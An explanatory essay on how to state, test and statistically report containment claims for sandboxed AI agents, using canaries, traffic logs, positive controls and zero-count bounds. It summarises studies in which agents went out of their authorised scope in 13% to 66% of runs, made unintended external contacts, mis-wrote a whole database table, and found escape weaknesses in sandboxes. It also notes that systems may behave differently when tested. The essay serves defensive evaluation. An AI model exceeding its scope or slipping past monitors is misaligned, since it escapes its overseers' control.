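# Testing containment claims for sandboxed AI systems: what refutes them and how to report the counts

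## What a containment claim says and what would refute it

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to limit what a program or an AI system can reach. Programmers have long used sandboxes to run code they do not trust. AI developers use them to test agents, which are AI models that work through a task over many steps by writing code, running commands and reading the results. After such a test, the developer usually wants to make a containment claim, which states that a named system, in a named environment, causes no external effects except the permitted ones. An external effect is any change or contact that the system causes outside the sandbox. The subject became pressing in the summer of 2026, when the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their own containment failures.

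Suppose a company uses an agent to repair a faulty accounting program. The agent runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a real one. It may download software packages from one server in the company's network, and the operators mean to block everything else. After three hours the accounting program passes its tests, the operators delete the virtual machine, and an engineer writes in the report that the agent "caused no unpermitted external effects." The claim may well be true, but a sceptical colleague would not know how to begin checking it.

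### What the claim has to fix

The word "it" in a containment claim has to identify the system precisely enough for someone to run that system again, including the model, its version, and the tools, instructions and time limit it was given. If the developer updates the model, earlier runs are evidence about a different system.

A containment claim also needs a defined boundary. The package server, the physical machine that hosts the virtual one, the disk that the next test will reuse, and the engineer who reads the agent's output could each be inside or outside it. Each choice is defensible and produces a different claim.

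The operators have to write down the list of permitted effects before the run. Downloading a package is on the list and uploading one to the same server presumably is not, but people could dispute that afterwards if it isn't written down. The operators also have to state the period the claim covers. Three hours is the obvious choice, unless the agent left something behind that could act a week later.

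Finally, someone has to name the instrument that would record a crossing, which is one confirmed external effect that was not permitted. The instrument could be a log of all network traffic at the edge of the sandbox, or a canary, which is a machine or address placed as a tripwire that nothing has a permitted reason to contact. The log covers many destinations, while the canary detects only contact with itself, and neither would record a changed file on the host machine.

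With these gaps filled, the engineer's sentence might read: "Between 9:00 and 12:00 on 3 March, version 4.1 of the agent, with the listed tools, opened no connection from this virtual machine to any address except the package server, according to the traffic log at the edge of the test network." This claim is much narrower, since it covers only network connections, but the colleague now knows what would refute it.

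### One crossing against any number of clean runs

Developers usually want to claim more than that the sandbox held for three hours in March. They want to conclude that it holds the agent in every run, including next month's, where a run is one execution of the system on a task from start to finish. That conclusion is a universal statement. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper wrote that seeing any number of white swans does not justify concluding that all swans are white. A single black swan is enough to refute that conclusion. Popper traced this asymmetry to logical form, because singular statements can contradict a universal statement but no number of them entails it.

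If a sandbox fails in run 57, the claim that it holds in every run is false, but a thousand clean runs would not prove the claim true. Popper called a theory that has survived severe tests "corroborated", and a corroborated theory can still fail the next test.

Popper also held that a statement conveys more about the world the more it prohibits. He did not count "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" as empirical, because it prohibits nothing and so no weather can refute it. The length of the permitted list therefore matters. If operators let an agent contact every address in the company, their containment claim is unlikely to be refuted, but readers learn very little from it.

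Popper conceded that a refutation can always be dodged by changing a definition after the fact or adding an assumption made for the purpose. In containment, an operator might be tempted to decide, after a contact turns up, that the address was internal all along. Popper's answer was a rule of method that scientists do not do this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes the corollary that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". Operators may repair the sandbox or narrow the claim, but they then have a new claim, and the old clean runs do not automatically count towards it. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) treats this cycle as normal. It proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as Popper thought scientific theories do and as the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought even mathematical theorems do.

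This assumes that the counterexample is real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes Popper's logic, in which one genuine counter-instance is enough to refute a theory, from his method, which allows for measurement errors that only look like refutations. Popper therefore wanted refuting reports to take the form "There is an X at Y" and to be testable by others. A report that the agent's machine opened a connection to a specific address at 10:42 has the right form. The connection counts as a crossing once someone has confirmed it, which is why the definition above includes the word "confirmed".

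### What a clean log depends on

Checking such a report means relying on instruments, and the physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, part of a book first published in 1906, that anyone who reads an instrument is already trusting a whole group of theories. In one of his examples, Newton took light to consist of tiny projectiles, which, together with several other assumptions, implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Something in Newton's system was therefore wrong, but in Duhem's view the experiment did not show which part. Physicists might have kept the projectiles by changing something else in the system.

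The prediction "the log will contain no unpermitted connection" follows from the containment claim only if we also assume that the log covers every route across the boundary, that it ran the whole time, that the agent could not edit it, and that no other program used the same address. If an unpermitted connection does appear, one of these assumptions may be false and the containment claim may still be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes this as the general situation after a failed prediction, since one can abandon a background assumption and keep the hypothesis.

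An empty log is the more awkward case for containment because either a perfect sandbox or a crashed logger can produce it. Investigators tend to examine an empty log less closely than an alarm because it is the result everyone hoped for, although interpreting it depends on nearly all the same assumptions.

A run can therefore end in three ways: the instrument recorded a crossing and somebody confirmed it, the instrument was working and there was no crossing, or the run is unmeasured because nobody can show that the instrument would have recorded a crossing. An unmeasured run belongs in the report, but not as a clean run, because it adds no evidence that the sandbox holds.

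Engineers tell measured runs from unmeasured ones with a positive control, a deliberate, harmless boundary crossing that tests whether the instrument would record a real one. Laboratory scientists do the same when they run a sample known to contain a virus through a test for that virus. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who cannot take a patient apart to find the fault as a watchmaker can with a watch. A test engineer is better placed than Duhem's physicist here, because the engineer can separate the logger from the rest of the system and test it alone.

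If the sandbox works, a harmless control message sent from inside will never reach the canary, and its absence could mean either that the barrier held or that the canary isn't working. The engineer therefore has to open the barrier briefly for the control or send the message from just outside it, which tests the canary but not the rest of the path. There should be another control at the end of the series, because one at the start cannot reveal that the logger failed halfway through. If the final control fails, every run since the last successful control counts as unmeasured, unless other records show when the fault began. A control on one route provides no evidence about any other route.

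Earlier writing on containment came close to this idea. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, asked what a container for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at or above human level, would have to provide. They listed six requirements:

- no unintended channels in or out, including radio interference and information that persists between tests
- log files and debugging information that the system cannot falsify
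- reliable checks, among them tripwires that shut the system down and that it can neither remove nor inspect in detail
- the ability to rerun a test on the same inputs and get the same result
- a reset that restores the hardware to a pristine state
- isolation between tests that run at the same time

They added that no software then available met all six. Much of the list concerns evidence. Falsified logs, missing tripwires and unrepeatable tests do not necessarily let anything out, but they leave researchers unable to tell whether anything got out. The list does not ask for a demonstration that the tripwires fire, which a positive control provides.

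### How far Herley's argument applies

The security researcher Cormac Herley takes a more sceptical view in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), arguing that much of what people say about security cannot be tested at all. We can observe a system fail, but we cannot observe that it never will, because that depends on an open-ended future. This makes it impossible to refute a claim that some measure is necessary for security. Refuting it would require a system that lacks the measure and is secure anyway, and no observation can identify such a system. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the advice against such passwords, because someone could still break into the account later.

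Herley argued that defensive measures therefore only accumulate in practice, because a new attack can justify adding a measure but no evidence can ever justify removing one.

A claim of sufficiency, by contrast, can be refuted. As Herley says explicitly, one successful attack refutes the claim that a measure is enough to keep attackers out. A containment claim is also a claim of sufficiency, namely that a particular sandbox is enough to keep a particular system's unpermitted effects from getting out. The argument therefore doesn't undermine containment claims, but it does undermine much of the advice that surrounds them. "An agent with any internet access is not contained" is a claim of necessity if it is about what will eventually happen, and years of running without incident on limited access would not count against it. The claim that every sandbox eventually fails has the same defect.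 Herley's remedy is to specify a period within which the predicted event must happen, so that the prediction can be checked when the period ends.

Limiting the claim to an interval also helps the developer. Herley's asymmetry applies to claims about an open-ended future, and three hours on 3 March are over. If the log covered every route within the claim, the developer can use it to establish whether the claim about those three hours is true. They can't use it to show that the same holds for the next run, though a reader can easily assume so without noticing.

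Herley's analysis also assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, since otherwise no statement about outcomes could be refuted. Containment claims likewise need a working instrument to detect external effects. Herley objects to elastic conditions such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker" because nobody can show that they have been met. The containment equivalent would be "no meaningful external effects". If a developer decides what is meaningful only after seeing the effect, the claim can't be refuted and is not worth much.

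A claim that containment has improved also has to state the condition under which a difference should appear. Suppose a developer adds a second barrier and says that containment is now better. As long as the first barrier holds, outcomes will be the same with or without the second. Herley makes the comparison with ships, where passengers have the same voyage with or without lifeboats unless the ship sinks. With a sandbox, the developer can often create the necessary condition by switching off the first barrier in a controlled test and checking whether the second one holds.

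### Zero crossings, or a rate below a limit

Under the exact criterion used so far, the claim is that no crossings occur, and a single crossing refutes it. A statistical criterion is weaker. It requires the rate of crossings to be below a stated limit at a stated confidence, for example below 1% of runs at 95% confidence.

The same evidence can refute the exact claim and support the claim of a rate below 1%. Suppose that 1,000 independent runs, all of them measured, produce one crossing. The exact claim is false, however many clean runs follow. The data support a rate below 1%, because the highest rate compatible with them at 95% confidence is about 0.47%. If the one crossing comes in 100 runs, that figure rises to about 4.7%, and the data neither support nor contradict a rate below 1%. Four crossings in 100 runs would be real evidence against the claim, since a true rate of 1% would produce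 four or more in only about 2% of such series.

Which criterion fits depends on the kind of barrier and how much harm a crossing could do. A limit of 1% makes sense for stray contacts with a harmless internal server, but little sense where one crossing could do serious damage. The developer has to choose the criterion before the test. A developer who announced zero crossings, found one in 10,000 runs and then described the sandbox as 99.99% effective has swapped one criterion for the other, and Popper's rule excludes rescuing a claim this way. The new figure may be correct and useful, but the original claim is still refuted.

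### What zero in 100 runs allows

The most common result so far is no crossings, but this does not show that the rate is zero. Medical statisticians have dealt with the same problem. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) explains how to interpret a zero count. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) sets out the reasoning for surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths.

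Let p be the true probability of a crossing in one run. The probability that a run is clean is then 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the smaller this number gets. The upper bound is the value of p at which a completely clean series would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

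For large n, we can simplify the equation by taking natural logarithms of both sides. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np ≈ 3. This gives p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three.

With no crossings in 100 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the crossing rate is 2.95% by the exact formula and 3% by the rule of three. The result is therefore compatible, at that confidence level, with a sandbox that fails in about three of every hundred runs.

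| Clean independent runs | Upper bound, exact formula | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |

The upper bound stays above zero no matter how long the series is, so clean runs alone cannot establish the exact criterion. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which had reported a major vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds for these series ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations.

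The upper bound is a worst case, not an estimate. It means that a rate above 3% would have made a clean series of 100 quite surprising. It does not mean that the sandbox probably fails 3% of the time or, strictly speaking, that there is a 95% chance of a rate below 3%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that bounds chosen for the sake of caution can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends stating prior knowledge openly and combining it with the data. This advice has some merit, since an engineer who knows that the test machine has no network hardware knows much more than "0 in 100". But the developer and the sceptic often disagree about exactly that prior knowledge, so it seems best to publish the count and the bound in any case and to argue for anything stronger separately.

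The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the 1983 argument to safety tests of AI models and gets the same figure as the table, 299 clean trials for a rate of 1%, provided the trials are approximately independent. Repeated runs of one task may not be. If an agent does ten tasks ten times each and behaves much the same way every time, what counts as a separate trial is closer to the task than to the run. The result is then roughly 0 in 10, and the upper bound is about 26%.

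Unmeasured runs shrink the series in the same way. If the logger was down for 40 of the 100 runs, the result is 0 crossings in 60 runs, and the upper bound is 4.9% even assuming those 60 were independent. A developer may not yet know on the day of the announcement that some runs went unmeasured. A count is preliminary until measurement, search and outside checking are all complete, because both of its numbers can still change. A later search may find a missed crossing, and a failed positive control may remove runs from the total.

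## A small study with a tripwire machine: zero contacts in the runs that were measured

*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, September 2026), a small study, had to correct a count of this kind. It tested an AI agent that looks for security flaws in web applications, mainly to see whether a second model that reviews the agent's findings makes its reports more accurate. It also includes a ledger of the agent's contacts outside its assignment and the damage it did. The ledger is useful here because it records no contacts with the canary (the tripwire machine) but several external contacts in the same runs.

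In the agent, a language model plans the test and proposes actions, and ordinary software checks each action against the authorised scope before carrying it out. The targets were Juice Shop and VAmPI, two free training applications with deliberate security flaws. They ran in disposable containers, isolated environments that an operator can delete and rebuild. A canary was on the same network but was not a declared target, so any contact with it would have meant that the agent had left its scope.

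Moutesidis ran three series of tests. The pilot had 15 runs on Juice Shop, three for each of five versions of the system. One version was complete, and the other four each lacked one control. A confirmatory study of 20 runs and a further study of 40 followed. Moutesidis preregistered both, fixing the design in writing before the first run.

### The fifteenth run

The pilot's first write-up gave the safety result as "canary contacted zero times in 15 of 15 runs". Moutesidis then instructed a language model to attack the pilot's conclusions. The review overturned most of the pilot's statistics and found that the write-up had counted one run as a zero even though contacts with the canary were not being recorded in that run. The corrected result is zero contacts in 14 measured runs, with 1 run unmeasured.

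The upper bound on the contact rate hardly changes between 15 clean runs (18.1%) and 14 (19.3%), and neither bound is low enough to be reassuring. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same exact bound for small trials of new treatments. They warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients were unharmed.

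The correction matters more for the exact claim that "the agent never contacted the canary during the pilot." That claim covers 15 runs, so 14 observations cannot establish it. If the agent did contact the canary in the remaining run, the claim is false and the true result is 1 in 15, with an upper bound of about 28%. Readers can work out both possibilities from the corrected count, but reporting "15 of 15" would hide the unmeasured run from them.

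The missing run was the first in the flagship arm, where an arm is a group of runs with the same configuration. In the pilot, memory and other state carried over between runs within each arm, so only the first run of an arm started cold. The two measured flagship runs were therefore both warm. Two clean runs give an upper bound of 78%. Every run in the two later studies started cold, so the missing run would have been the most comparable with them.

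An instrument set up late misses the earliest runs, when the operators know least about how the system behaves. It therefore seems too generous to treat the gap as if it could have affected any of the 15 runs by chance.

In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that when a trial reports no adverse events, reviewers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical studies with antisense oligonucleotide therapies* includes only studies that reported on the event being analyzed, because a study that does not mention it may have had no events or may not have reported them. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) requires software monitoring to make the same distinction.

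A false zero can also arise without anyone misjudging a missing run. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated an agent that emails the clients of a small asset manager and scored its behaviour for six kinds of breach. A summary table left out one of the six, so a breach that had occurred in 17 of 20 runs appeared as zeros. Other silent faults in the simulation led Voroshilov to invalidate six pilot runs and discard another 45. One of these faults had put the forbidden records out of the agent's reach, so the agent could not have misused them. Voroshilov found this fault by searching for ways the simulation might be protecting the agent; no failing test had revealed it.

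### What "measured" means here

Moutesidis reports no positive control for the canary in any of the three series. "Measured" therefore means only that the canary was set up to record contacts, and readers have to trust that it worked. Nothing in the study suggests the canary was broken, but a single deliberate contact before and after each series would have shown whether it was working.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a study of decoys that divert automated attackers, monitored connections more carefully. Before each arm, the researchers checked that the log recorded blocked connection attempts. The log covered every connection attempt and name lookup except the permitted ones, whereas a canary covers one machine.

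They were also careful with denominators. In one arm, 31 of the 40 tasks produced a valid run, and the attacker broke into the real application in none of them. They calculated an upper limit of 11.2% from the 31 valid runs. (They used a two-sided interval; the one-sided bound used here would be 9.2%.) They added that none of the arm's 38 recorded runs, including the seven invalid ones, ended in a break-in, which shows that the exclusions did not hide any bad results. In another arm, they disqualified a run because the attacker's tool had tried to fetch something from an external host, even though the barrier blocked it. They were counting break-ins rather than containment failures, but containment testers could report their runs in the same way.

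### Zero in 20 and zero in 40

The two preregistered studies recorded no canary contacts, and Moutesidis counts all their runs as measured.

| Series | Canary contacts | Upper bound, if runs are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 0 of 14 measured, 1 unmeasured | 19.3% |
| Confirmatory study | 0 of 20 | 13.9% |
| 40-run study | 0 of 40 | 7.2% |
| Both preregistered studies together | 0 of 60 | 4.9% |

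The canary count was a minor outcome in the confirmatory study, with no hypothesis attached. Moutesidis had not set a maximum acceptable contact rate, so the study had no statistical criterion to pass or fail.

Moutesidis's abstract reports zero contacts in "60 of 60 runs", which accurately describes what the canary recorded. The 4.9% bound in the last row needs more justification, because the formula assumes that every run had the same probability of a contact. All 60 runs used the same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and started cold. But 40 of them had Juice Shop as the target and 20 had VAmPI, and the agent's controls differed between arms.

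Something survives even if the probabilities differ. Let p₁ to p₆₀ be the probabilities of a contact in each run, with average p̄. If the runs are independent, the probability that all of them are clean is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₆₀) ≤ (1 − p̄)^60,

because a product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. If the average were above 4.9%, a clean series would therefore have had a probability below 5%. So the pooled bound holds for the average over this particular mixture of runs.

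The upper bound from all 60 runs does not hold for each part of the mixture. Suppose the agent never contacts the canary when it tests Juice Shop but does so in 10% of VAmPI runs. There would still be about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of seeing no contacts in all 60 runs, so the data do not rule this out. For VAmPI alone, the 20 runs give an upper bound of 13.9%.

Statisticians who pool event rates from different studies usually allow for such variation. In *Pooling overdispersed binomial data to estimate event rate*, Young-Xu and Chan (2008) pooled 41 groups of patients taking antifungal drugs, whose event rates ranged from 0% to 13.89%. Their model, which lets each group have its own rate and estimates how widely the rates are spread, gave a summary rate of 3.44%. The same model would not help much with the canary data, because a series of zeros contains almost no information about how the underlying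 rates vary, so the case for pooling has to rest on knowledge of how the runs were alike.

Adding the pilot would bring the total to 74 runs and lower the bound to 4.0%, but the case for doing so is weak. *A tutorial on pilot studies* allows researchers to combine pilot data with the main study if the sampling frame and methods are the same. Here they were not, because ten of the 15 pilot runs inherited state from an earlier run and most of the pilot's arms lacked a control that the later studies kept. *A review of current practice in the design and assessment*, which covers publicly funded British clinical trials, distinguishes internal pilots, which are planned as the first phase of a trial and included in its analysis, from external pilots, which stand alone and are left out of it. Moutesidis's pilot was external, and Moutesidis treats it as an exercise in finding defects and excludes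 it from the 60 runs.

The independence of the runs is doubtful even within the confirmatory study. The runs were designed to start cold, but in at least one, a working file left over from an earlier run briefly directed a write to the record of a run that had already finished. The agent corrected this at once and no wrong data remained, but Moutesidis still lists keeping each run's working files separate as an open item.

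### The same runs and a wider claim

Moutesidis's ledger also lists contacts that the canary could not have recorded.

The system's crawler, which maps an application by following its links, followed a redirect from Juice Shop to the application's public page on a code-hosting site. This happened in the pilot, in most of the confirmatory runs, and in 11 of the 20 Juice Shop runs in the 40-run study. Each confirmatory run also made one external DNS lookup, a request to translate a domain name into a network address.

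In all 20 runs of the confirmatory study, the system contacted something outside the lab, but it never contacted the canary. The first run was enough to refute the claim that the system contacted nothing outside.

An operator could reasonably include name lookups, and perhaps redirects to a public page, on the list of permitted effects. If the list contains only the declared target, both contacts count as crossings, even if they are harmless. Moutesidis calls them incidental but wants tighter control of the name lookup when the target is not public.

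Whether these contacts refute a claim also depends on how the claim defines the system. They refute a claim that the whole agent was contained, because the crawler is part of the agent and its request left the lab. They might not refute a claim about the language model's choices, since the crawler is conventional software and nothing suggests that the model decided to visit the code-hosting site.

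Moutesidis had to investigate a suspected contact with a cloud provider in one run. A code review after the study concluded that there had been no contact, because the relevant checks run only if the target's pages mention certain names, and Juice Shop's pages do not. This is a good argument, but it depends on reading the code correctly. With a complete traffic log, Moutesidis could have checked for the contact directly.

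The ledger also omits a query that Moutesidis mentions among the deviations in the 40-run study. The query, sent to the public records of website certificates, contained the name of a container and returned nothing. It was trivial, but anyone who counted external contacts from the ledger alone would get the wrong number.

Moutesidis claims only what the canary supports, describing the result as "a canary-contact count, not a general containment guarantee" without asserting that the agent stayed within scope in every run.

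### Damage that stayed inside

The most harmful events in the confirmatory study happened inside the container. In two runs, the agent mistakenly changed every row of a database table instead of one. It reported both mistakes itself. The tables belonged to the training application, and Moutesidis rebuilt its container before every run, so the damage did not carry over.

Containment concerns where an effect occurs, not how severe it is, so neither write counts against a containment claim, while a DNS lookup that harmed nobody may refute one. The sandbox contained both writes, but the agent might have done the same to a real customer's database, where no container would have limited the damage. A developer would omit the writes by reporting only crossings, or the lookups by reporting only harm.

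Because of these writes, Moutesidis added a sentence to the agent's instructions after run 11. It prohibited writes of this type if they could affect more than one record. Since the instructions are part of the system under test, a strict reader could split the 20 runs into 11 and 9, with upper bounds of 23.8% and 28.3%. Treating them as one series seems reasonable, because the new sentence has nothing to do with network contacts. That is still a judgement, which readers can make for themselves only because Moutesidis disclosed the change.

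### How hard the runs tested the boundary

The agent's task involved only the declared targets, and it probably had nothing to gain from contacting the canary. Zero contacts in these runs is therefore weaker evidence of containment than zero contacts in runs where the agent had a reason to go beyond those targets.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, created such a reason. It gave eight models 30 tasks in which the goal lay outside the stated scope, so an agent could finish only by breaking the rules. Depending on the model, agents went out of scope in 13% to 66% of runs. Caldwell and colleagues regard these figures as a ceiling for tasks that also have a permitted solution. The figures may be somewhat high in any case, because an AI judge supplied many of the verdicts, and a human expert who audited 50 positive verdicts agreed with only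 36.

The count also depended heavily on the detection method. A mechanical check, which looked for the forbidden answer in the agent's final output, caught 227 violations. The judge, which read the full record of each remaining run, flagged another 331. For Claude Opus 4.8, the mechanical check found 17 violations in 180 runs, and the two methods together found 54. Like the mechanical check, a canary raises alarms that are hard to dispute but covers only a small part of what could go wrong.

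Perfect scores on a fixed set of tests have the same weakness. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) reports scripted escape tests on each version of a sandbox for coding agents. The first version passed 52 of 52, which would give an upper bound of 5.6% if the tests were independent samples of everything an agent might try, but they were not. The AI agents that built and attacked the sandbox demonstrated four serious weaknesses in that version. The second version passed 60 of 60 and had four more, and the third passed 98 of 98 and had one. The final version passed 200 of 200, and the attackers found no serious weakness. The 100% pass rate therefore could not distinguish the weak versions from the final one.

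Moutesidis tested only two lab targets, with orchestrating models from one family. The study is also a self-evaluation, and the models that graded the agent's findings came from the same family as the agent. That shared family affects the accuracy scores more than the canary count, which required no model's judgement. But the pilot's canary count required none either, and it was still wrong until the review. Moutesidis plans a human check of the graded findings, but it does not cover the canary records, and he has not released the raw captures from the runs. The canary counts remain preliminary because nobody outside the study can recount them yet.

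## How much a clean series of tests can show about a rate

Moutesidis's 60 clean runs are compatible with an average contact rate of up to 4.9%. More clean runs would lower that bound, but a developer planning a test wants to know how many are enough and whether that many would be practical. Kaur works this out for safety tests in which evaluators send a language model a fixed set of prompts and count the harmful answers. Most of Kaur's examples use 520 prompts, the size of one such set, AdvBench.

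### Weighing a clean result

Kaur compares two hypotheses about the rate of harmful answers. Under one the rate is elevated, at p_u, and under the other it is acceptable, at p_s, which Kaur usually sets at half of p_u. A model with rate p gives n harmless answers in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n.

To update on a clean result, readers multiply their prior odds on the elevated rate by Λ₀. The further Λ₀ is below 1, the more the result favours the lower rate.

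Suppose the rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A model with a 1% rate would get through 520 prompts cleanly about 0.5% of the time, and a model with a 0.5% rate about 7.4% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities, Λ₀, is 0.073, so after a clean result a reader who started at even odds should favour the lower rate by about 14 to 1. If the rate is instead either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean result is likely either way (59% and 77%). Λ₀ is then 0.77, and the same reader should favour the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1.

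This calculation works for any yes-or-no outcome if a fixed rule decides the outcome, its probability is the same in every trial, and the trials are approximately independent. Where those conditions hold, a containment tester can count runs instead of prompts and crossings instead of harmful answers. There will usually be fewer trials, because a run can take hours.

Crossings are harder to detect than harmful answers. An evaluator can check every answer, but a crossing on a route that no instrument covers leaves nothing to judge. If an instrument records only a fraction s of crossings, clean runs bound s × p, and the bound on p is 1/s times as large. For a canary that would record one crossing in five, no contacts in 100 runs gives an upper bound on p of about 15%, compared with 3% for a canary that would record every crossing. Kaur makes the related point that the measured rate of harmful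 answers depends on the model, the test procedure and the scoring rule, so a stricter judge raises it even if the model stays the same.

A sandbox's crossing rate may also be exactly zero, a case Kaur's two hypotheses leave out. Setting p_s to zero turns Λ₀ into (1 − p_u)^n, the expression behind the upper bounds in the earlier sections. Distinguishing a 1% crossing rate from a 0.5% rate to the same standard takes about twice as many clean runs as the 299 needed to distinguish 1% from zero, because 1% and 0.5% produce more similar results.

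However the rate is calculated, test results carry over to real use only if the system behaves the same way when it is not being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) responds to this concern by proposing a method for restricting the safety claims that developers draw from evaluations.

### How many runs are enough

To plan a test, a developer chooses the factor τ by which a clean result should multiply the odds, and solves for n:

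n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / (p_u − p_s).

With p_s at half of p_u, Kaur's formula gives these numbers of independent clean trials:

| Shift in the odds | p_u = 1% | p_u = 0.1% | p_u = 0.01% | p_u = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (τ = 0.5) | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 times (τ = 0.1) | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 times (τ = 0.01) | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

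Each time the rate falls tenfold, detecting the same proportional shift takes ten times as many tests. AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough to detect a tenfold shift from a rate of 1%, but not a twofold shift from 0.1%.

Kaur derives τ = 1/(L × O₀), where releasing an unsafe system would be L times as bad as a needless delay and O₀ is the prior odds of the elevated rate. A developer with L = 100 and even prior odds needs τ = 0.01, or 915 clean trials at 1%. A sceptic who uses the same L but starts at 10 to 1 in favour of the elevated rate needs 1,372. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a series was long enough without either being mistaken.

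Two theorems follow from the formula. Let N be the largest number of independent trials anyone can afford. For a given τ, there is a boundary at approximately

p_min = −ln τ / [N(1 − r)],

where r is p_s divided by p_u. If the elevated rate is above p_min, some affordable clean series shifts the odds by the desired factor. If it is below p_min, no affordable clean series does, however varied the prompts are. The proof is short. Λ₀ falls as n grows and moves towards 1 as the rate shrinks, so the best anyone can do is a clean series of length N, and p_min is the rate at which that series just reaches τ.

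For N = 100,000, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000 for a doubling of the odds and about 9 in 100,000 for a hundredfold shift. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift that one result can produce on a fixed budget. Rescoring or regrouping the same results cannot raise this ceiling, because neither adds information about the system.

Kaur does not claim that any of this mathematics is new. A developer cannot use the theorems to determine which side of the boundary a particular system is on, because its true rate is unknown. Clean results are still useful below the boundary, since a clean series of 100,000 independent runs gives an upper bound of 0.003%, but they can't distinguish a rate of one in 100,000 from half that rate. For such cases, Kaur advises looking for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger test sets.

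Showing that a rate has improved takes even more trials. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new one has halved a 1% rate. With 520 trials of each, the chance is about 23%, so a developer who tests an old and a new sandbox 500 times each could easily miss an improvement of that size.

### When one failure outweighs a clean series

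Kaur also asks what a single failure in n trials would show. The likelihood ratio is then

Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^(n−1).

The factor 1/r appears because one failure is 1/r times as likely per trial under the elevated rate. The remaining trials are clean, and they count towards the lower rate as before. A clean result and a single failure carry equal weight in opposite directions when Λ₀ × Λ₁ = 1. Taking logarithms gives, approximately,

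p = ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)].

Kaur calls this the "crossing rate" because two curves cross there. "Break-even rate" is a clearer name here, because "crossing rate" could be mistaken for the rate of sandbox boundary crossings. With r = 0.5, the break-even rate is 0.13% for 520 trials and about 7 in a million for 100,000.

Below the break-even rate, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean series. At 0.1%, for example, 520 clean trials favour the lower rate by 1.3 to 1, while one failure favours the higher rate by 1.54 to 1. At one in 100,000, one failure provides over 250 times as many bits of evidence as a clean series, because the clean series provides almost none.

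Above the break-even rate, the clean result is stronger, and Kaur's abstract describes it as "outweighing a single reproduced failure". That phrase is easy to misread, because a single failure can favour the same rate as the clean result. In 520 trials, we would expect about five failures at a rate of 1% and between two and three at 0.5%. A single failure is fewer than expected at either rate, so it favours the lower one, by about 7 to 1. The clean result favours the lower rate by 14 to 1. Kaur explains later in the paper that a single failure starts to favour the lower rate at twice the break-even rate. Both of the paper's examples of a stronger clean result lie beyond that point, so in both, a single failure would also favour the lower rate and the clean result has no opposing evidence to outweigh.

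A single failure still refutes an exact claim, even when it favours the lower rate. Kaur treats whether a model can produce a harmful answer at all as a separate question. A reproduced failure is strong evidence that it can, limited only by the chance of a false positive. If the behaviour is rare, a clean series of any feasible length is almost no evidence that it can't.

### Why a sharper test beats a larger one

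The same formula applies to more active tests, such as a campaign in which an expert spends days trying to provoke the behaviour. Let q₁ be the probability that the campaign succeeds if the system is unsafe, and q₀ the probability if it is acceptable. Each unsuccessful campaign multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds with probability 0.9 against an unsafe system (q₁) and 0.1 against an acceptable one (q₀). One unsuccessful campaign then favours the hypothesis that the system is acceptable by 9 to 1. About 4,400 clean prompts would provide the same evidence if the rates being compared were 0.1% and 0.05%. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, five unsuccessful campaigns provide less evidence than that single one, and if q₀ equals q₁, no number of campaigns can distinguish the two hypotheses. A test therefore needs a high success rate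 against unsafe systems and a much lower one against acceptable systems.

For a sandbox, the unsafe hypothesis might be that the barrier has a particular kind of gap. If a crossing is impossible without that gap, and each campaign would find it 90% of the time if it existed, two failed campaigns reduce the odds of a gap to a hundredth of what they were. Passing Nguyen's scripted escape tests, by contrast, gave little evidence of safety, since early versions of the sandbox passed all of them and still had serious weaknesses.

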